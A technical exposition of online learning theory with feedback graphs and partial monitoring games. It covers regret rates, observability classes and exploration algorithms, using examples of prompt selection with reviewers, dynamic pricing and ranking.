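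A graph can be strongly observable even if no action reveals its own loss. Alon and colleagues give the example of a police officer who chooses one of several places to patrol each day. The daily crime report shows what happened everywhere else, but the officer can't tell whether anyone planned a crime at the chosen place and ran away. The regret is still at most 5√(T ln N), the same rate as with full information. The officer learns little about a favourite place while patrolling it, but finds out what happened there on every day spent elsewhere.

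In the weakly observable example, answering yes or no reveals nothing, and asking the reviewer reveals both losses but counts as an error. This is nearly the same problem as one in which each check adds one error to the learner's total, and it has the same T^(2/3) rate. The weak domination number δ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal the losses of all the actions that fail the strong condition. Here δ is 1, because asking the reviewer reveals both losses.

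For such graphs, Exp3.G uses a smallest possible set of these revealing actions as its exploration set. It then sees each hidden loss with probability at least γ/δ, and its regret is at most

$$\gamma T + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\delta T}{\gamma} + 2\eta N T$$

The first term is the loss from exploring, and the third is the noise from exploring too little. Setting γ = (δ ln N/T)^(1/3) and η = γ²/δ makes the first three terms equal. With ten actions, a million rounds and δ = 1, the learner explores in 1.3% of rounds and the bound is about 43,000.

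For the lower bound, Alon and colleagues make every revealing action as bad as possible. The argument is then the same as for paid checks, with δ in place of the price c, and it gives the rate in the table. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds are very far apart. In the case with ten actions, the lower bound on regret is only 38.

No method can guarantee sublinear regret on unobservable graphs. Suppose answering the user has a loss of ½ in every round, while referring them elsewhere has a loss of either 0 in every round or 1 in every round. If the learner never observes the loss of referring, it can't tell these two cases apart, so its regret is at least T/4 in one of them, whatever it does.

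### One missing arrow

Suppose reviewers in the grouped example can't see the answers sent out from one prompt, though they can still grade its unsent drafts. This removes one self-loop from a graph with 50,000 arrows. Choosing any of the other 49 prompts in the group still reveals this prompt's loss, but choosing any of the 950 prompts outside the group doesn't, so the graph is only weakly observable. The minimax regret rises from order √T to order T^(2/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and other factors.

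In the hard case, the 49 related prompts are always wrong, while the hidden prompt is almost as good as the best prompt in another group. The learner has to send a wrong answer each time it observes the hidden prompt's loss.

Removing both arrows between two prompts in the same group does much less harm, raising α from 20 to 21 and leaving the rate at √T. With full information, removing one action's self-loop also makes little difference, because all the other actions still reveal that action's loss. But removing one more arrow to the same action changes the rate to T^(2/3), even if hundreds of other actions still reveal its loss. Alon and colleagues point out that removing at most two arrows can make any strongly observable graph weakly observable.

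The graph may also change from round to round. For strongly observable graphs, the learner only needs to see each graph after acting, and the average of the independence numbers replaces α. For weakly observable graphs, seeing the graph only after acting can raise the regret to order N^(1/3)·T^(2/3), because even if one action would reveal every loss in each round, the learner has to guess which one.

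### Links that hold only some of the time

A reviewer in a hurry may grade only some of the related drafts. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) models this by giving each arrow its own unknown but fixed probability of working in each round. The learner first takes every action in turn to estimate these probabilities. It then chooses a threshold ε, ignores arrows whose estimated probability is below ε, and runs an ordinary graph algorithm on the rest. A low threshold keeps more arrows but makes the learner wait longer for those that rarely work.

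If the remaining graph is strongly observable with independence number $\alpha_\varepsilon$, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_\varepsilon T}{\varepsilon}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. If it is only weakly observable, the rate is (δ_ε/ε)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and the learner achieves the lower of the two over all thresholds. Esposito and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general.

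Suppose that each prompt always reveals its own loss, and reveals the losses of the others in its group 10% of the time. Keeping only the self-loops gives α_ε/ε = 1,000, and keeping all the arrows gives 20/0.1 = 200. The groups then cut the regret by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, instead of 7. If the links worked less than 2% of the time, the learner would do better to ignore them. The theorem is informative only when T is larger than about N³, which is a billion rounds for 1,000 prompts, so it is of little use for a game of a million rounds.

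### When the learner never sees the graph

To weight a loss correctly, the learner has to know which other actions would have revealed it. A seller often can't know this. Someone who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower price, but the full graph of which prices reveal which losses depends on the most the buyer would have paid, which the seller never learns. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2016) studies learners that see only the losses their own action reveals.

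Against an adversary, hiding the graph can remove the whole benefit of the extra observations. When the construction by Cohen and colleagues is applied to 1,000 prompts and a million rounds, every prompt is wrong half the time except the best one, which is wrong 49.6% of the time. Arrows to the ordinary prompts fail at random in 0.8% of cases. Arrows to the best prompt fail just as often, but only when its answer is right. A learner using any other prompt therefore sees the best prompt being right and wrong equally often, just like the rest. The learner can identify the best prompt only by using it, so the regret is of order √(NT), as with bandit feedback, even though more than 99% of the arrows work and the independence number is at most 9 in every round.

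If the learner might not see its own loss either, sublinear regret can be impossible. Cohen and colleagues describe a game with two actions and strongly observable graphs in which every learner's regret is at least T/16.

Reviewers could produce a similar bias without any adversary. If they check related drafts only after finding an error, errors will be overrepresented in the learner's feedback. An operator can prevent this by having reviewers grade a fixed set of related drafts regardless of the first verdict and record which ones they graded.

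The benefit returns if the losses are random and don't affect which arrows work. In that case, Cohen and colleagues achieve a regret of order √(αT), up to logarithmic factors, without ever seeing the graph. Their learner tries a random action, sets aside every action whose loss it has seen, and continues with the others until it has seen each loss once. In the grouped example, this takes 20 rounds instead of 1,000. After enough repetitions, the learner drops the actions that are clearly worse. Esposito and colleagues can allow adversarial losses with a hidden graph because their arrows also fail independently of the losses.

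### Easier losses, changing questions and users who react

An operator rarely knows whether losses will be random or adversarial. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give algorithms that handle both cases. For strongly observable graphs, the regret is of order √(αT) against an adversary, up to logarithmic factors, and of order α(ln T)³/Δ for random losses, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the second best. For weakly observable graphs, the regret for random losses also grows only as a power of ln T. With α = 20 and Δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, α(ln T)³/Δ falls below √(αT) only after about a trillion rounds.

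Regret can be much lower when the best action has a small total loss, L*. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound of order √(αL*) + α on strongly observable graphs, up to logarithmic factors. If the best prompt makes 10,000 errors in a million rounds and α is 20, √(αL*) is about 450, compared with about 4,500 for √(αT). The learner lowers the probability of actions whose losses it seldom sees. This changes how often it sees the other losses, so it has to solve for probabilities that are consistent with its own rule. Earlier work showed that a standard bound in terms of L* is impossible for weakly observable graphs.

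The best prompt depends on the question, so contextual versions of the problem describe each question to the learner before it acts. Zhang and colleagues summarize several approaches. One predicts the loss of every action from the description, and assumes that the learner's class of prediction functions contains the correct one. An extension to graphs that the learner doesn't know beforehand also predicts how likely each action is to reveal each loss. Another approach lets the learner use what it sees in one context to make choices in others.

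Users may also react to earlier answers, for example by losing trust after a bad one. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had taken the same action in every round. If losses depend on a limited number of recent actions, the learner can achieve regret of order T^(2/3) for strongly observable graphs and T^(3/4) for weakly observable ones, up to logarithmic factors. It does this by repeating each action for a block of rounds, so that the effects of the previous action wear off. More arrows can't bring the rate back to √T, because T^(2/3) is the best possible rate even with full information when losses can depend on the previous action.

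### Finding the best action

Sometimes an operator only wants to choose a prompt before deployment, and errors during the test don't matter. Chen and colleagues show that finding a prompt within ε of the best, with 95% confidence, takes on the order of Σ ln(m_k + 1)/ε² rounds. In the grouped example, this is about a ninth of the rounds needed without the groups.

A missing self-loop does less harm when the goal is to find the best action. *Pure Exploration with Feedback Graphs* (Russo, Song and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a bandit problem with one extra action that reveals the rewards of all the others. When the goal is low regret, removing one self-loop from this graph raises the regret rate from √T to T^(2/3). The paper reports no such jump when the goal is to find the best action, because taking a bad action to get information adds nothing to the loss.

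They also found a case where no amount of data is enough to identify the better action. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, links work only some of the time, and a failed link also shows up as 0. A learner that doesn't know the graph can't tell a bad action with reliable links from a good action with unreliable ones. The problem disappears if the learner can see which links worked. A review database has the same problem if it stores "wrong" and "not graded" as the same value.

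### When similar outputs get different verdicts

Most of these results assume that an arrow reveals the true loss. Drafts that rest on the same claim nearly satisfy this assumption, because what the reviewer finds out about the claim applies to all of them. A shared template alone is much weaker grounds for an arrow, since two answers about drug doses can be identical except for the drug's name, and one can be right while the other is dangerous.

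Copying verdicts between such outputs can prevent the learner from finding the better one. Suppose there are two prompts, one wrong 30% of the time and the other 10%, and the learner applies every verdict to both. Their estimated losses are then always equal, so the learner uses each half the time. It makes 100,000 more errors in a million rounds than the better prompt would, and this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

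Random disagreement is easier to handle if the learner knows how common it is. Mannor and Shamir require only that the estimate from each arrow be correct on average and never too large. If the verdict on one draft matches the true grade of another 90% of the time, and the mismatches are random, the learner can estimate that grade as (v − 0.1)/0.8, where v is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right". But if the true rate of agreement is 80%, this estimate is off by 12.5 percentage points on average. *Online learning with noisy side observations* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2026, dating from 2016) gives each arrow a weight for its quality and obtains a regret of order √(α*T), where α* is an "effective independence number" that accounts for the weights.

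Systematic errors are worse than noise because they don't average out. In *Breaking the $T^{3/4}$ Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (2026), Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi allow every arrow to be off by up to ε on average. They needed this for a pricing problem, in which the response to one pair of prices gives approximate information about others. For random rewards, the regret is of order

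$$\sqrt{\alpha T} + \varepsilon T$$

up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the arrows in the grouped example are better than plain bandit feedback over a million rounds only if ε is below about 2.7%. Over a billion rounds, the limit falls to about 0.09%, because a bandit learner eventually finds the best prompt without relying on the arrows at all.

These papers are theoretical and don't measure how often language-model outputs from the same template fail together. An operator can test this by having reviewers grade both drafts in randomly chosen pairs from the same group. If the two grades match in all of 110 pairs, the operator can be 95% sure that the average rate of disagreement is below about 2.7%. But the theorem requires every arrow to be accurate, which a low average doesn't guarantee. If drafts from one of the 20 templates disagreed 30% of the time and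 all the others always agreed, the average would be only 1.5%.

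## Partial monitoring: which feedback rules permit learning, and how fast

With a feedback graph, the learner sees only the losses of actions. But a shop that quotes a price sees only whether the customer bought, so it can't tell how much more a buyer would have paid. Partial monitoring is the general theory of such games, in which the signal can be any function of the learner's action and the outcome. Its main theorem sorts all games with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes by how fast the minimax regret grows.

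### Two tables

A finite partial monitoring game consists of a loss table and a signal table, each with one row per action and one column per outcome. The learner knows both tables from the start. In every round the adversary picks a column and the learner picks a row, neither knowing the other's choice. The learner then sees the signal table's entry for that row and column, but not the outcome or its own loss.

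The symbols in the signal table have no meaning of their own. What counts is which outcomes produce the same symbol in a row, because an action can't tell those outcomes apart. Apple tasting looks like this:

| Action | Good item | Bad item |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | loss 0, signal "good" | loss 1, signal "bad" |
| Reject | loss 1, no signal | loss 0, no signal |

Regret depends only on differences between actions, so subtracting the same number from every entry in a column of the loss matrix leaves it unchanged. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) uses this to simplify games with two actions. If we subtract the loss of rejecting from each column, rejecting always has a loss of 0, while accepting has a loss of −1 for a good item and 1 for a bad one. Apple tasting is therefore a bandit game with a single arm, which the player can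 either pull to see the result or skip.

In dynamic pricing, the outcome is the most that a buyer would pay. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, let the seller lose the difference between the buyer's limit and the asking price after a sale, and a fixed amount after a refusal. With three prices and a loss of 2 for a refusal, the tables are:

| Asking price | Buyer pays at most 1 | Buyer pays at most 2 | Buyer pays at most 3 |
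|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loss 0, sale | loss 1, sale | loss 2, sale |
| 2 | loss 2, no sale | loss 0, sale | loss 1, sale |
| 3 | loss 2, no sale | loss 2, no sale | loss 0, sale |

### A game with a price on information

Suppose every question has the answer A or B. The learner can predict A, predict B, or ask. Asking reveals the answer but has a loss of c, whatever the answer is.

| Action | Answer is A | Answer is B |
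|---|---|---|
| Predict A | loss 0, no signal | loss 1, no signal |
| Predict B | loss 1, no signal | loss 0, no signal |
| Ask | loss c, signal "A" | loss c, signal "B" |

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) use this game as an example in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, with a spam filter that can answer "don't know".

Let p be the share of questions whose answer is B. The average loss is p for predicting A, 1 − p for predicting B and c for asking. The best action for each value of p is then:

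```
c = 0.3    |-predict A-|------ask------|-predict B-|
       p = 0          0.3             0.7          1

c = 0.6    |-----predict A-----|-----predict B-----|
       p = 0                  0.5                  1
```

The learner has the most trouble when p is close to a boundary. If p is a distance ε from the boundary, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² observations to find out which side p is on.

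At c = 0.3, asking is one of the two best actions at each boundary. Close to the boundary, asking has an average loss at most ε above the best action's, so 1/ε² questions add only about 1/ε to the regret. The learner can instead settle for the wrong action next to the boundary, which adds at most εT. The smaller of these two amounts is largest at ε = 1/√T, where both are √T.

At c = 0.6, the only boundary is at p = 0.5. Predictions there are wrong about half the time, so asking has an extra loss of about 0.1 however small ε is. The questions now add about 0.1/ε² to the regret, while choosing the wrong prediction adds about εT. This is the same trade-off as for checks with a fixed price, and it leads to the same rate, T^(2/3). For any c above ½, the extra loss per question is c − ½ and the regret is of order

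$$\left(c - \tfrac12\right)^{1/3} T^{2/3}$$

With c = 1 and a million rounds, this is about 7,900, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants. Learning is slower when the learner can get information only from actions it would otherwise have no reason to take.

When c = ½, asking is never better than both predictions, but it ties with them at p = 0.5. When p is ε away from 0.5, asking loses only ε more than the better prediction, so the calculation for c = 0.3 applies and the rate is √T. Lattimore and Szepesvári give this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every c above 0 and up to ½. If c is 0, the learner can always ask and has no regret.

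The rate changes abruptly at c = ½, but the regret over a given number of rounds changes gradually. If c is 0.501, the formula above exceeds √T only after about a million rounds. So an operator who isn't sure whether the loss from a referral is slightly more or slightly less than half the loss from an error has little reason to worry.

### Cells, neighbours and observability

The diagram generalizes to any finite game. An action's cell is the set of outcome frequencies for which that action is best. With two outcomes, the cells are segments of a line, and with three they are parts of a triangle. In the game above, the cell for asking is a segment if c is below ½. If c is above ½, the cell is empty, and the literature calls such an action dominated. If c equals ½, the cell is a single point that also belongs to the cells of both predictions, which makes asking a degenerate action.

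Two actions are neighbours if their cells have full dimension and share a boundary one dimension lower, which is a point for two outcomes and a line segment for three. An action that isn't best always has a neighbour that does better, so the learner can find the best action by comparing only neighbours.

It doesn't need to know the losses of two neighbours, only the difference between them. Write $\ell_a(i)$ for the loss of action a under outcome i, and $\Phi(k,i)$ for the signal that action k produces. Actions a and b are globally observable if there is a function v, which assigns a number to each pair of action and signal, such that for every outcome i

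$$\sum_k v\big(k, \Phi(k,i)\big) = \ell_a(i) - \ell_b(i)$$

For the two predictions, v can be −1 when the learner asks and sees "A", 1 when it asks and sees "B", and 0 otherwise. Importance weighting then turns v into an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two predictions' losses.

Two neighbours are locally observable if the learner can do this using only actions that are best along their entire shared boundary. These are the two neighbours and any duplicate or degenerate actions that tie with them there. A game is locally observable if all its pairs of neighbours are. The game above is locally observable if c is at most ½. If c is higher, the two predictions become neighbours and asking isn't best at their boundary, so the game is only globally observable.

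When a game has two outcomes, every action reveals either the outcome or nothing, so Antos and colleagues have a simple test for local observability. They order the actions by their cells, from left to right. If we ignore degenerate actions that reveal the outcome, the game is locally observable unless two adjacent actions both reveal nothing.

With more outcomes, the rate can be T^(2/3) even if asking has a cell of its own. Suppose each question has four possible answers and c is 0.6. If all four are equally likely, a guess is wrong 75% of the time, so asking is better. But if two are about equally likely and the other two are very unlikely, a guess is wrong only about half the time. The learner still has to ask to find out which of the two is more common, at an extra loss of about 0.1 per question, and this makes the rate T^(2/3).

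Dynamic pricing has a similar weakness. Consider two markets in which 48% of buyers would pay 3:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who pay at most 1, 2 and 3 | 47%, 5%, 48% | 41%, 11%, 48% |
| Average loss when asking 1 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Average loss when asking 2 | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Average loss when asking 3 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The best price is 1 in the first market and 3 in the second. In both markets, every buyer accepts a price of 1 and 48% accept a price of 3. The seller can tell the markets apart only by charging 2, which 53% of buyers accept in one market and 59% in the other. But a price of 2 is much worse than the best price in both markets.

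### Four classes and nothing in between

The classification theorem covers every finite game:

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is at least as good as all others under every outcome | 0 | Asking is free |
| Easy | Locally observable, with at least one pair of neighbours | √T | Asking costs at most ½, apple tasting, bandits |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | Asking costs more than ½, dynamic pricing |
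| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | Predicting without ever seeing a signal |

In a trivial game, the learner takes the one best action in every round. If a game has two neighbouring actions, regret of order √T is unavoidable, even with full information. The argument is the same as for Hedge. If the outcomes are random and their frequencies lie on the boundary between the two actions, one will usually do about √T better than the other by chance.

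Easy games allow regret of order √T because informative actions add little regret exactly when the learner needs them, as in the game with c = 0.3. *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012) uses the same trade-off to explain the √T rate for all easy games with random outcomes.

For hard games, the learner can take informative actions in about T^(2/3) rounds. It then knows the differences between actions to within about T^(−1/3), so its choices in the other rounds add about T^(2/3) more regret. For the lower bound, Bartók, Foster and colleagues show that every game without local observability has pairs of outcome distributions like the two markets above. Two neighbouring actions produce the same signals under both distributions, but which one is better depends on the distribution. The proof moves the two distributions closer together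 as T grows, so the learner needs more observations from worse actions to tell them apart.

No rate falls between √T and T^(2/3) because each table is finite. Along the boundary between two neighbours, the extra loss of an informative action is either zero everywhere or a fixed positive amount at some point, and the adversary can choose that point. Strongly observable, weakly observable and unobservable feedback graphs have the same three rates for the same reason.

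Researchers took almost two decades to complete the theorem. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that every finite game either has linear regret or permits regret of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz proved that Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's algorithm achieves T^(2/3), and that no algorithm does better in a version of label-efficient prediction where requesting a label counts as an error. This left open which games permit a faster rate. Antos and colleagues answered that question for almost all games with two outcomes, including apple tasting. In 2011, Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári introduced local observability and settled the case of random outcomes. Foster and Rakhlin soon extended the √T rate to adversarial outcomes, and the two groups combined the results in a joint paper published in 2014.

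The joint paper left out adversarial games with degenerate or duplicate actions, such as the game above with c = ½. Lattimore and Szepesvári closed this gap in work published in 2019. They see no reason to think degenerate games are rarer in practice than others. They also found that earlier proofs for adversarial outcomes had wrongly exchanged an expectation and a maximum, and they gave a new algorithm with a simpler proof.

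### Outcomes that no signal distinguishes

The prediction game is hopeless if the learner can't ask for the answer. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, calls an equivalent game "matching pennies in the dark". If the answer is always A or always B, the learner can't tell which, so in one of the two cases it is wrong at least half the time and its regret is at least T/2.

A game can be hopeless even if most outcomes produce distinct signals. Bartók, Foster and colleagues give an example with two actions and six outcomes:

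| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 | Outcome 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss of action 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both actions reveal which of the first four outcomes occurred, but outcomes 5 and 6 look the same. Action 2 is better under both, but the ambiguity can still prevent learning. Suppose outcome 1 occurs in 45% of rounds and the ambiguous signal appears in the other 55%. If the signal always means outcome 5, the average losses are 3.2 for action 1 and 3.8 for action 2. If it always means outcome 6, they are 3.75 and 3.25. The learner can't find out which action is better, and its regret is at least 0.27 per round in one of the two cases. The same problem can arise if reviewers record a minor fault and a serious one under the same code.

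Regret is a poor measure for such games because every learner has linear regret. *Minimizing Regret* (Rustichini, 1999) proposed a weaker goal, which compares the learner's average loss with the lowest average loss that a player could guarantee if it knew how often each action produces each signal, but not which outcomes lie behind the signals. In the example, choosing between the two actions with a coin flip gives an average loss of 3.5 whether the ambiguous signal stands for outcome 5, outcome 6 or a mixture. Either action alone could give an average loss of 3.75 or more. The benchmark is therefore 3.5, and for matching pennies in the dark it is ½.

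No finite game is hopeless by this standard. Lattimore reports that the best achievable regret is at most of order T^(2/3) in every finite game, and that some games require regret of that order. But games no longer divide neatly into classes, since Lattimore constructs one with nine actions and eight outcomes in which the rate is T^(4/7), apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of T.

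The game has two hidden quantities, u and v, and knowing the sign of either one is enough to choose a best action. Some actions have a large fixed loss and are needed to measure v. Others measure only u, and their extra loss is about |u| + |v|. The learner first takes every action about T^(4/7) times, which measures both quantities to within about T^(−2/7). If either is clearly positive or negative, the learner can choose a best action. If not, both must be small, so measuring u now adds little loss. The learner then makes T^(6/7) more observations, which measure u to within about T^(−3/7). If the sign of u is still unclear, guessing it wrong adds a loss of only about T^(−3/7) per round, or T^(4/7) in total. Lattimore conjectures that the full list of exponents for Rustichini's goal is 0, ½ and the infinite sequence 2/3, 4/7, 8/15, ….

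### Ranking when annotators grade only the top results

Zhang and Tewari (2023) applied the classification to search results and recommendations in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*. In each round, the learner ranks the same m items, and annotators grade only the top k as relevant or irrelevant. The grades can change between rounds. Each ranking is an action and each pattern of relevant items is an outcome, so with ten items the loss table has about 3.7 billion entries. The theorem's conditions are still easy to check because the table is so structured.

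The rate depends on how the operator scores a ranking. Discounted cumulative gain gives less credit to relevant items that appear further down, and pairwise loss counts the pairs in which an irrelevant item is above a relevant one. With either measure, the regret is of order T^(2/3) if k is at most m − 2, and √T if k is m − 1 or m. For ten items, annotators would have to grade at least nine to get the faster rate, since grading eight gives the same rate as grading one.

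This is because two rankings that differ only in the order of the last two items are neighbours, and to compare them, the learner needs to know which of these items is relevant more often. If k is at most m − 2, the learner can't find this out from either ranking, so it has to move one of the items to the top, where it may not belong.

Precision@n counts the relevant items among the first n and ignores their order. With this measure, the rate is √T for every k, even k = 1, where annotators grade only the first item. The learner can put any of its n chosen items first without changing the score, so it can get each of them graded over time at no extra loss. Deleting duplicates (rankings with the same loss but different signals) from the table would remove this advantage.

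Normalized versions of these measures can be much harder to learn. Chaudhuri and Tewari showed earlier that regret grows linearly for three of them if annotators grade only the first item.

### Infinite tables, large constants and unreliable answers

The four classes depend on the number of outcomes being finite. Lattimore shows that with infinitely many outcomes, for every exponent from ½ to 1 there is a game whose regret grows with that exponent, again up to slower-growing factors. The four classes still hold for some structured games. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves this, up to logarithmic factors, for random outcomes when the number of actions is finite and losses and signals depend linearly on an unknown vector. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) finds the same observability conditions and rates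 against an adversary. A full classification for continuous actions is still open.

The theorem also doesn't specify how large the regret will be. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, warn that the constant in front of the rate differs between games and is poorly understood. Earlier bounds for easy games contained a constant that could be arbitrarily large even for fixed numbers of actions and outcomes. The paper removes this constant for easy games without degenerate actions, and removes the logarithm of T from the rate for easy games.

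But for many streams, the worst-case rate is too pessimistic. Suppose that asking incurs a loss of 1, rounds are independent, and one of the two answers is correct 60% of the time. A learner that asks 700 times and then always predicts the more common answer has a regret of about 420 in a million rounds, whereas the worst case is in the thousands. More generally, Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári prove that when outcomes are random and their frequencies stay away from the boundaries that cause the difficulty, √T regret is possible even in a hard game such as dynamic pricing. Their algorithm achieves this without requiring advance knowledge that the frequencies are favourable.

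A more serious limitation in practice is that the learner has to know the signal table. Suppose again that asking has a loss of 1, but that the reviewer makes mistakes in 5% of rounds. In one case, A is correct 55% of the time and all the mistakes turn an A into a B. In the other, B is correct 55% of the time and all the mistakes turn a B into an A. The reviewer reports each answer half the time in both cases, so the learner can't tell them apart however often it asks. In at least one of the cases, it makes at least 50,000 more errors in a million rounds than it would by always making the better prediction. A 5% error rate in the reviews therefore turns a hard game into a hopeless one. If the mistakes are random and equally likely for both answers, and the learner knows how common they are, it can correct for them, and the rate is T^(2/3) again.

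## Algorithms for partial monitoring games

In a partial monitoring game the learner never sees its losses, so it can't run Hedge on them. It can run Hedge on estimated losses if it can build the estimates from the signals it receives. The algorithms differ mainly in how they choose the actions that produce those signals.

### Turning signals into loss estimates

In one partial monitoring game, the learner predicts A, predicts B, or asks for the answer at a loss of c. If the learner asks with probability p and sees "A", it adds 1/p to the estimated total loss of predicting B. If it sees "B", it adds 1/p to the estimated total for predicting A. When it doesn't ask, it leaves both totals unchanged.

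Other games spread the evidence over several actions. In the pricing game with three prices, the seller can compare prices 1 and 3 by scoring a sale at price 2 as +½ and a refusal as −½, and a sale at price 3 as +1½ and a refusal as −1½. For every type of buyer, the two scores add up to the difference between the losses:

| Buyer's limit | Score at price 2 | Score at price 3 | Sum | Loss of price 1 minus loss of price 3 |
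|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −½ | −1½ | −2 | 0 − 2 |
| 2 | +½ | −1½ | −1 | 1 − 2 |
| 3 | +½ | +1½ | 2 | 2 − 0 |

The seller can quote each buyer only one price, so it divides each score by the probability of quoting that price. If it quotes a price of 2 in 1% of rounds, a sale at that price adds 50 to the estimated difference. The seller finds the scores before the first round by solving one linear equation per outcome. Global observability means that these equations have a solution for every pair of neighbouring actions.

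In some games, the signals determine the differences between the actions' losses but not the losses themselves. These differences are enough for Hedge, because adding the same number to every action's total loss multiplies every weight by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Exploring at a fixed rate

The estimates are correct on average only if the learner has some chance of taking every action that contributes a score. In *Regret minimization under partial monitoring*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2006) analysed an algorithm that ensures this in much the same way as Exp3.G. With probability γ, the learner draws one of the N actions uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows Hedge's probabilities. It then divides the scores for the signal by the probability of the action taken and adds the results to the totals.

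Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, give a short proof for this kind of exploration. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let v be the size of the largest score. The learner takes each action with probability at least γ/N, so the squared estimate from one action averages at most v²N/γ. Adding this up over N actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \gamma T + \frac{\eta N^2 v^2 T}{\gamma}$$

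The last two terms involve the same trade-off as in Exp3.G. For a given γ, the best learning rate makes the first and last terms of order √(T/γ). This has the same order as γT when γ is of order T^(−1/3), and the regret is then of order T^(2/3). With the best constants, the bound is 3(NvT)^(2/3)(ln N)^(1/3).

For the pricing game with a million buyers, the seller quotes a random price 1.8% of the time and the bound is about 106,000, in the units of the loss table. This guarantee is weak, because in the two markets described earlier, a seller who always chose the wrong one of prices 1 and 3 would lose only 30,000. A third of the algorithm's random quotes are also at price 1, which reveals nothing because every buyer accepts it. The algorithm explores just as often in easy games, where √T regret is possible.

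### Why neighbours are cheaper to compare

The proof of Hedge's regret bound weights the noise in each action's loss estimate by the probability that Hedge gives that action. In apple tasting, with losses measured relative to rejecting, a learner that accepts with probability p adds −1/p to the estimate for accepting when it accepts a good item and 1/p when it accepts a bad one. The square of each round's estimate averages 1/p, but the proof weights it by about p, so the product is about 1 however rarely the learner accepts.

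The learner must still keep each estimate from exceeding 1/η. Accepting with probability at least η is enough, and η is of order 1/√T. Ignoring constants, that means exploring in 0.1% of a million rounds instead of 1%.

This doesn't work if the learner has to ask for answers and incurs a loss of 1 each time it does. The noise in the estimates for the two predictions is then of order 1/γ, and Hedge may keep assigning both of them high probabilities while the learner rarely asks.

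A locally observable game with many actions lies in between. The learner can compare each pair of neighbours using the signals from those two actions, and add up these comparisons along a chain to compare actions that are further apart. The estimate becomes very noisy if the actions at both ends of the chain have high probabilities and one in the middle has a low probability. Drawing actions directly from Hedge's probabilities can therefore fail even in an easy game.

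### Exploration by optimisation

Suppose asking has a loss of 0.25, and Hedge assigns probability 60% to predicting A, 30% to predicting B and 10% to asking. Predicting A and B equally often has an average loss of 0.5 whether the answer is A or B, so the learner can move 30 percentage points from each prediction to asking. This lowers its expected loss by 0.15 for either answer and raises its chance of seeing the answer from 10% to 70%.

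Lattimore and Szepesvári turn this into a general method. Hedge proposes probabilities q, and the learner then solves a convex optimisation problem for the probabilities p that it will actually use and for the scores G. Here $G_b(a,i)$ is the score that action a's signal under outcome i contributes to the estimated loss of action b:

$$\min_{p,\,G}\;\max_i\left[\frac{\sum_a (p_a-q_a)\,\ell_a(i)+\text{bias}}{\eta}+\frac{1}{\eta^2}\sum_a p_a\sum_b q_b\,\psi\!\left(\frac{\eta\, G_b(a,i)}{p_a}\right)\right]$$

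with $\psi(z) = e^{-z} + z - 1$. The first sum is the extra loss from using p instead of q. The bias is zero if the scores add up to the exact loss differences, and the last part is the noise term from Hedge's proof. The learner solves this problem for the worst outcome i, because it doesn't know which one will occur.

If V is the largest value of this minimum over all q, the regret is at most ln N/η + ηTV. The rate then depends only on how V behaves in each type of game. In the table, s is the largest number of different signals a single action can produce.

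| Game | Limit on V | Regret bound | Ten actions, s = 2, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | ½ | √(2T ln N) | 2,146 |
| Bandit | N/2 | √(2TN ln N) | 6,786 |
| Locally observable, no degenerate actions | 3N³s² | 2sN^(3/2)·√(3T ln N) | 332,000 |
| Globally observable, no degenerate actions | C/√η | 3(CT/2)^(2/3)·(ln N)^(1/3) | depends on C |

Ten-armed bandits belong in both the second and third rows of the table, so the general bound for easy games can be almost fifty times too high. The constant C depends on the game and can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

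The proof for easy games uses a minimax theorem to reverse the order of play, so that the adversary reveals the outcome frequencies before the learner chooses p. The learner then knows which action is best, and moves probability from worse actions to better neighbours until probabilities never decrease along the chains that lead to the best action. This doesn't raise the expected loss, and every action keeps at least 1/N of its original probability. No comparison now relies on an action much rarer than the one it helps to estimate, which limits the noise. The argument proves that a good p exists, and the learner finds one numerically.

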